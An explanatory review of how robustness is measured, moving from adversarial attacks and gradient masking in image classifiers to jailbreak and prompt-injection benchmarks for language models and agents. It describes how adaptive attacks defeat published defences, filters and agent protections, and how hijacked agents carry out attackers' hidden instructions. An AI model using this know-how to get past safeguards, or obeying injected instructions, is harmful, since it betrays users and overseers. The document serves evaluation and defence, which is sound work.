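Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all ten everyday alterations, using images of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. This raised the share of accuracy the network retained under Gaussian noise from 81% to 96%, but under a white-box PGD attack the share rose only from 0% to 1%.

This doesn't contradict the modest benefit that Ford and colleagues found, because the attacks were too strong to reveal a small improvement. Their L∞ budgets ran from 0.005 to 0.05, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In a 224 × 224 colour image, even the smallest budget permits an L2 change of 1.9. Training on noise could increase the L2 distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.6, and the model would still fail almost every time.

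Ford and colleagues measured distances image by image. This method can detect such small shifts and explain where they come from, but their formula covers only Gaussian noise and they tested few models. Training on one kind of alteration and testing on another shows whether a developer gains any useful protection. The ResNet-18 is the more relevant evidence for someone who has only a noise score and wants to know about attacks.

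A model that resists attacks better than another can still score lower under noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small L∞ attacks far better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues explain that the adversarially trained network violates the assumption of a flat decision boundary, apparently because it learned to round each pixel towards black or white.

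Laugros and colleagues later proposed a training method that improved both kinds of robustness, but the ResNet-50 they trained this way still lost most of its accuracy under a white-box attack.

A poor noise score is more informative than a good one. Frequent errors under noise usually mean an attacker can find errors nearby. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had since shown to be ineffective, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test takes little compute and would have given an early warning, though the MNIST network shows that failing it doesn't prove a defence useless.

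### When nobody is attacking

When inputs are altered by chance, the probability of failure is the right thing to measure. An error that random noise would produce once in 10²³ attempts doesn't matter for a camera in a locked factory, even if the misclassified image is very close to an ordinary one. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks, whose inputs don't normally come from an adversary. They propose probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to be robust with at least a stated probability.

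Webb, Rainforth and colleagues add in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can't expect a perfect vision system, but needs to know how often it fails. Webb and colleagues choose a distribution of inputs and calculate the probability that an input drawn from it makes the network fail.

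Plain sampling works badly when failures are rare, so they use a method called multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the tenth that come closest to causing a failure.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then vary each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it farther from failure than the group's cut-off.
3. Repeat until the cut-off reaches actual failure, then multiply the shares kept at each stage. Six stages that each keep a tenth give a probability of one in a million.

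Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Ten billion plain samples per property missed eight of them, while splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes. Splitting can also estimate failure probabilities far too small for a test set to measure, but the researchers could check its accuracy against plain sampling only for the more common failures. They warn that the method may not suit cases with an effective adversary, who needs only one nearby error, however rare.

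Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn the idea into a pass mark for each image, with a tolerance ρ. An image counts as a success if

$$P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\big)\le\rho$$

where δ is a random change within the budget. With ρ at 1%, the model may fail on up to one in a hundred of the changes. As ρ approaches zero, the test approaches the worst case. They argue that a few rare changes cause much of the accuracy that adversarial training sacrifices, so a model that can ignore them should do better on ordinary images.

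The tolerated failure probability has to suit the use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would fail about every three seconds at a failure probability of 1%, and about every nine hours at one in a million. The random changes also have to resemble those the camera will encounter in use, since a low failure rate under Gaussian noise does not imply a low failure rate in fog.

PRBench, a benchmark introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, compares 13 training methods across 222 models. Its surprising finding is that adversarial training usually improved robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per number:

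| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, noise 0.03 | All images right, noise 0.03 | All images right, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The ordinary model kept 97.6% of its correct answers under mild noise but none under attack. Training on noise raised the share kept under noise to 99.1%, but the model still kept none under attack.

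Zhang and colleagues calculate noise scores only over images the model classified correctly without noise, but they calculate attack scores over all images. To make the two comparable, the last two columns multiply each noise score by clean accuracy, which counts the original errors as errors. After this adjustment, the PGD-trained model falls from best to worst under mild noise, about ten points behind the noise-trained one. It has a clear lead only under the stronger noise, where a model trained on Gaussian noise matches it, classifying 79.6% of all images correctly with a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

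This weakens Zhang and colleagues' cautious hypothesis that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. When nobody attacks the factory camera, the noise-trained models make fewer mistakes, and training on uniform noise took a tenth as long per pass through the data as training on PGD attacks. For a content filter that anyone can probe, their zero accuracy under AutoAttack outweighs both advantages.

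## Why can a model pass an adversarial test and still be easy to attack?

A model can pass an adversarial test because the attack missed errors within the budget. Sometimes the tester stopped the attack too early or set it up badly. In other cases, the model's gradients mislead the attack while the errors remain, which is called gradient masking. Between 2018 and 2020, three large re-evaluations retested dozens of published defences. Many scores fell by tens of points, and some fell to zero.

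### A flat slope next to an error

Consider an image with a single pixel of brightness x = 0.50, and a budget of 0.10. The correct label leads the wrong one by

$$\text{lead}=0.5-8(x-0.5)$$

The slope is −8 everywhere, so PGD brightens the pixel, and the label becomes wrong once x passes 0.5625. Now suppose the developer adds a step that rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before the model classifies it:

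| Brightness | After rounding | Lead | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to just under 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

At 0.50 the slope is now zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the image counts as a success for the model. Yet brightening the pixel by 0.05 causes an error. Without the rounding, the attacker needed a change of more than 0.0625, so the defence has made this image easier to attack while making the test result look better.

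An attacker can easily find this error without using the slope, because a random brightness within the budget gives the wrong label a quarter of the time. A white-box attacker can also run the model with the rounding in place but use the slope of the original formula to decide which way to move. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works here because rounding changes the pixel only slightly, so the original slope still points towards the error.

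### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort the gradient masking that a defence causes by design into three types, and each calls for a different attack.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because one step of the calculation, such as rounding or thermometer encoding, isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. BPDA gets around this by replacing that step with a smooth function when it calculates the gradient.

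Random gradients, which the paper calls stochastic, arise when a defence changes the image or the network at random each time. Suppose that brightening a pixel helps the attack in 60% of the random draws and hurts it in the rest. The gradient from a single draw then points the wrong way 40% of the time, but the average of about 100 draws points the right way about 98% of the time. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its developers dismissed an attack over many random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging the gradients, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

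Vanishing gradients come from long calculations. The gradient of a calculation with 100 stages is a product of 100 slopes, so if each slope is one half, the gradient is about 10⁻³⁰. If each slope is two, the gradient explodes. PixelDefend, a defence that repeatedly adjusts an image to make it look more typical before classifying it, has this problem. BPDA can avoid this problem by treating the clean-up as if it left the image unchanged.

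The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can also vanish when a model's raw scores are very far apart. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, even with automatic step sizes, while the four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.2%. The model's developers had reported 43.2%, so they had evidently avoided this problem, but a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have reported almost double the AutoAttack figure.

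### Three re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences with claimed but unproven white-box robustness, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They attacked each one under the threat model its developers had chosen and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, reducing its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claimed robustness.

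By 2020, developers had begun to design adaptive attacks against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from ICLR and two similar conferences, although nearly all had undergone some adaptive testing. They picked the defences before knowing the results, so this is strong evidence that developers' own adaptive tests were unreliable. It isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general, because they aimed for a variety of ideas and skipped near-duplicates.

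Croce and Hein tested more defences with less effort on each, running AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers without adjusting it to the individual model. Among 49 models that give the same answer every time, accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, according to the results section (the introduction counts two exceptions). It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in eight. For randomised defences, it was more than 10 points lower in seven of nine tests. Across both groups, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in about a third of cases, though Talluri summarises the study as finding such drops "in most cases".

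The table gives some of the corrections. All the models classify CIFAR-10 images except the one with random resizing, which uses ImageNet.

| Defence | Published accuracy under attack | Corrected accuracy | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
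| Error-correcting codes (many networks with different tasks) | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net (deletes and rebuilds pixels) with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Early PGD-trained network | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Adversarial training on its own lost only three points of accuracy. Adding another defence often made the model less accurate under attack. Thermometer encoding reduced that accuracy from 47% to 30%, and ME-Net from over 40% to 32%. This is probably because developers generate the training images with an attack, so a defence that weakens the attack also leaves the model without the examples it needs to learn from.

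### One defence, from 48% to 0%

The Ensemble Diversity defence trains several networks together and encourages them to disagree about the wrong labels, so an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should mask gradients, but some of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defence scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. PGD, which starts from a random point, also did less damage than the same attack started from the original image, although random starts usually help.

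They suspected that the attacks had stopped too soon. The developers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can only just reach the edge of the budget in ten such steps, and only if it never changes direction. The researchers took the developers' own code and trained models and improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
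| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that attack | 0% |

The attack that removed the last 10 of the 48 points starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It was not available when the defence first appeared, but taking more and longer steps had already removed the other 38 points. The developers had run many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and probably failed on the same images for the same reason.

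### The same mistakes with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification is a more recent defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Removing the noise is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that the defence collapses under a correct attack. Earlier testers had used flawed gradients because it is difficult to calculate a gradient through all the stages of noise removal. They had also judged each image on a single purification.

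Testing each image with a single purification is too lenient when the attacker can submit an image repeatedly. If the purified image gets the right label 90% of the time, the chance that it does so 20 times in a row is 12%. Kassis and colleagues also broke a version that takes a majority vote over several purifications, which should reduce the effect of luck. According to Talluri, a second group independently confirmed the result. Both mistakes resemble ones that Athalye and colleagues described seven years earlier, so publishing a list of pitfalls evidently hasn't been enough to prevent them.

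Masking can also occur with a training method that normally works. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight, according to another 2025 paper in Talluri's review. A tester therefore can't assume a model is free of masking just because earlier models trained with the same method were.

### Scores that don't run an attack

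If attacks are unreliable, it is tempting to do without them. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the distance to the nearest error from the model's slopes. If the correct label's lead is m, and the lead never changes faster than a rate s near the image, then

$$\text{distance to the nearest error}\ge\frac{m}{s}$$

For the one-pixel model without rounding, this gives 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625, which is exactly right. Nobody knows the steepest slope of a large network, so CLEVER samples gradients at random points around the image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the maximum.

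With rounding, every sampled slope is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, although the nearest error is 0.05 away. Goodfellow made this objection in a 2018 report, arguing that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the change an attacker needs, and that its estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be one. He also argued that all functions on a digital computer behave like staircases, because computers round every number.

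CLEVER's developers replied that the score is a tool for network designers, who have full access to the model and can calculate its gradients with standard software. They have a point about digital computers, because the software differentiates the formula itself, so tiny rounding errors don't normally make the gradient zero. But the reply doesn't address a defence that rounds on purpose. Later in 2018 they extended CLEVER with BPDA to handle such defences. The evaluator then has to notice the masking and choose a suitable substitute for the gradient, which takes the same judgement as designing an adaptive attack.

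Newer attack-free scores are better suited to screening. RDI, a 2025 measure of how well a network separates the classes internally, is about 30 times faster than PGD. In Talluri's tests, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. That is good enough for deciding which models to test first, but RDI can't replace the test because the two methods order the remaining pairs differently.

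### Does every defence need its own attack?

The researchers who run the RobustBench leaderboard say that AutoAttack gives an accurate estimate for most models that meet their entry conditions, such as having useful gradients and no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues say that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively, and that someone has to design an attack for each defence. They argue that for any given attack, a developer can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, as rounding pixel values did with the PGD attack.

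The k-winners-take-all defence by Xiao and colleagues is a good example. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 18.5%. The defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the model's scores jump and a gradient is accurate only over a very short distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. AutoAttack had found most of the errors, but a reader could still have concluded from its 18.5% that the defence gave some real robustness.

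Croce and Hein make a good case for a test that needs no tuning. Even developers who tried to follow published guidelines often tested their defences badly, and such a test protects against lack of skill. It also stops a developer from choosing a convenient attack. Hand-made attacks are not always stronger, either. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the hand-made attack by Tramèr and colleagues, although the two teams may have tested different trained copies.

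The two positions are closer than they sound, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend running existing attacks as a sanity check. The leaderboard already combines the two approaches. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each defence's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy.

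AutoAttack's results for k-winners-take-all also hint that the score is too high. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.3%, so an evaluator should check for gradient masking before publishing the combined score.

The disagreement is about what a pass on AutoAttack, the standard test, means. Ordinary adversarial training adds no unusual parts to the network, so an attack has little to adapt to, and the AutoAttack score is probably close to the model's true robustness. For a defence that rounds, randomises, cleans up the image or rejects suspicious inputs, Tramèr and colleagues are right that a pass shows very little. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to a defence that rejects inputs, because the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

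### Can AI agents design the attacks?

The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated was about fixed programs. An AI agent built on a language model can read a defence's code, form a theory about its weakness and write an attack. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well agents do this.

Talluri reports that one agent broke 75% of the benchmark's simplified defences, which resemble exercises from a hacking contest, but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. Real research code depends on particular software versions and contains complications that exercises leave out. The two systems also swapped rank, so success on exercises seems a poor guide to success on real defences.

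Both results come from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. Even a success rate of 21% is useful, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the altered images. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, since the agent may have missed an attack that a person or a later agent would find.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed by comparing results that should stand in a known order. More steps can't make a well-designed attack weaker, so a one-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps. A larger budget should cause more errors, and a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one. The table lists checks based on the advice of Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues, with cases in which the warning sign appeared:

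| Check | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | Ensemble Diversity fell from 20% to 10% between 50 and 250 steps |
| Try a black-box attack | It does more damage than the white-box one | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 67% on images made to fool another model, but 80% under the white-box attack |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Accuracy stays above zero | Error-correcting codes scored nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5 |
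| Try thousands of random changes | They find errors that the gradient-based attack missed | An MNIST defence fell below 50% under random changes after resisting standard attacks |
| Swap one standard loss function for another | The results are far apart | Attacks on one detector succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another |
| Compare an adaptive attack with one that ignores the defence | They do similar damage | Mixup inference scored about 57% and 63% |

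If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a ten-class model can't score more than about 10%. The paper that proposed the error-correcting defence cites the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy never fell to this 10% limit, so the attack used in the test was missing adversarial examples that existed.

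A warning sign may have a simpler cause than masking. For the two loss functions, the developers' version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When the model was confident, the gradient was so small that the attack barely changed the input. The MNIST defence was so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given attempt. At 5%, an attacker who resubmits the same image has a better than even chance of an error within 14 tries.

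Evaluators can also record what happens during an attack. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on k-winners-take-all, the loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, which suggested that the gradients were of little use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined whether such records can show how robust a model is. Durgule trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, one against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the other against attacks with a budget of 0.2. Their average losses during an attack were similar, but at a budget of 0.2 the first network scored 8% and the second 68%.

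Durgule's comparison doesn't establish his conclusion that loss curves are an unreliable way to tell strong models from weak ones. He recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks also had similar accuracies, 73.0% and 75.3%. He also found that the gradient's direction changed much more between the first steps of the attack in the second network, which can make PGD less effective. Durgule used only PGD, with 20 steps and three restarts, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a sensible check on the 68%.

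Talluri's AUTO-ART automates some of these checks by looking for masking before it runs compute-heavy attacks. He reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed.

A defence can also show no warning signs and still have an inflated score. Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences they studied to withstand their attacks, because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have tested it properly. It used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, but an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class that the classifier picks. Targeting one wrong class at a time lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%, and from 55% to 37% in another version of the defence. Doubling the attack's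 steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the researchers stopped. They thought a much lower score was unlikely, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule it out without a proof.

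## Do the scores hold for language models and agents?

A robustness score for a language model holds only for the attacks, number of attempts and judge used to produce it. Unlike testers of image classifiers, testers of language models have no standard way to measure a change to an input or recognise a wrong answer, so two published attack success rates for the same model can be hundreds of times apart.

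### What changes with language models

Testers can measure a language model's accuracy under typing errors and rephrased questions much as they do for corrupted images, because the right answer stays the same. But most attacks on language models try to make the model do something it should refuse, so testers need to measure how much of its safe behavior the model retains. The baseline, in place of clean accuracy, is how often the model responds safely to undisguised harmful requests.

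Testers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts, so they can't set a budget like 8/255. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite may preserve it. Testers instead limit the kinds of attack, the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts.

Language models produce free text, and a response may begin with a refusal and then provide harmful information anyway. A judge has to decide whether each response counts as a failure. In large tests, the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the score.

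*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main kinds of attack by who carries them out. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to make the model act against the user's wishes, often by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents, models that can use tools to send messages, change files or run programs.

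### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

The nearest equivalent of retained accuracy is the resilience gap, a measure from the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, defines it as the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack:

$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe}_{\text{plain}}-\text{safe}_{\text{attacked}}$$

The latest results are in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran about 12,000 test prompts on 12 systems. They kept the prompts that at least two systems answered unsafely, then favoured those that most of the other systems handled safely. From these, two reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, for a total of 264.

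Eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, received the requests both as written and as altered by known jailbreak techniques. A group of language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, on how much practical help it gave. For most hazards, a response counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either scale.

The unsafe share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The final column of the table divides the safe share under attack by the safe share without one, as retained accuracy does:

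| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Resilience gap (points) | Safe share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 84.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 85.3% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 103.3% |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 91.5% |

Although the retained score was 91.5%, unsafe responses became 68% more common under attack, and those involving violent crimes became more than ten times as common. Maple and colleagues suggest that the hazards with the lowest unsafe rates on plain requests had the most refusals for an attack to overcome. Under attack, all 11 hazards had unsafe rates between 14.8% and 22.7%, so a low rate on plain requests was a poor guide to the rate under attack.

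Some of these figures come from very few failures. Each of the eight systems received 24 plain requests per hazard, for a total of 192 responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three failures. The margin of error for sexual content is nearly six points either way on the plain requests alone, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

The gap, which averaged 7.57 points, also varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smallest, so the average for the five larger ones was about zero. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

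A negative gap doesn't necessarily mean a system is robust. Maple and colleagues point out that the system may have failed to understand the altered request, or the judge the response. A system may also refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. A system that does nothing would be perfectly safe, just as the random guesser retained all its accuracy, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside a measure of capability.

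MLCommons also converts the unsafe rates into grades. "Good" means an unsafe rate 0.5 to 1.5 times that of a reference system, so it doesn't establish that a system is safe enough for any particular use. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

The benchmark covers single text messages to models without tools. It leaves out long conversations, agents and models available only through a company's service. Maple and colleagues tuned the attacks on three models and then used the same attacks on every system. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight systems tested, so its measured gap may be too large.

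In an earlier version, from October 2025, the gap for text models was 19.8 points. MLCommons reported that all 39 models tested had a jailbreak score worse than their ordinary safety rating. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the fall to 7.57 points is not evidence of progress.

Attack success rates can be very different in longer conversations. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models and criticised AILuminate and similar benchmarks for using single messages. The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% over several turns, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. For Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by 34.7 points. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one, so the longer attacks evidently missed weaknesses that the single messages had exposed.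 Neither score alone was therefore a good estimate of the worst case.

A model's robustness also depends on its settings. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and about half as often when its reasoning mode was on. A single score for the model would leave out this difference of more than 40 points.

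### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much a fixed test can understate an agent's vulnerability. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of one model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The agent receives an ordinary task and comes across data containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

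The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best succeeded 81% of the time. The share of attack attempts that the agent resisted therefore fell from 89% to 19%, although the model had not changed.

Nasr and colleagues made the same comparison for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

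Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The table gives three examples alongside CAISI's result:

| System or defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
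| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |

Filters that look for malicious text did little better. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, relies partly on a prompt that the attacker doesn't know. Keeping it secret helped only a little, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

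On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. The comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, but it still shows that the search missed attacks that people found.

These results closely resemble the earlier re-evaluations of image classifiers. They do not rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's own test procedure, and the tests differ. A success rate of 90% against these defences also does not apply to newer models with other protections.

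### Does every deployer face such attackers?

A company could reasonably object that few of its attackers have the resources of a leading research team. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, and they leave the question of how much an attack needs to later work. They also concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For a company that expects only such attacks, a test with common fixed attacks may be more realistic.

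Testers can also estimate the cost of an attack directly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with this method would cost more than $14,200, though a better method might cost less.

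With costs like these, the bank in the earlier example could compare an attacker's expenses with the possible gain. But the cost of discovering an attack matters less if others can copy it. The attacks that CAISI developed for office tasks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so a later attacker might need neither skill nor money. The objection is strongest for a system that few outsiders can reach and that can do little damage. For an agent that reads email from strangers and can send money, the adaptive result is the safer basis for a decision.

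### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attack, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent in this way, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. If every attempt has a 1% chance in every scenario, we would expect 100 attempts on each to succeed at least once in about 63 scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each succeed only in that one scenario.

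If the attacker's chance of success in each scenario stays constant across attempts, applying the formula to the average chance can overestimate the average result but not underestimate it. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

Several developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model, give results for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives those for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The final column applies the formula to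 the result for one attempt:

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Forecast if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
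| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

In every case, the success rate rose more slowly with more attempts than the formula predicts, but it still rose a lot. An attacker with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 was ten times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one. An excellent score for one attempt can therefore be a poor guide to the robustness of a service that anyone can use repeatedly.

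The fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress, because the tests and numbers of attempts differ. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the newer test with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes after Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. If every model faces the same attacks, even the result for 15 attempts is a score against fixed attacks, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 in particular might succeed more often.

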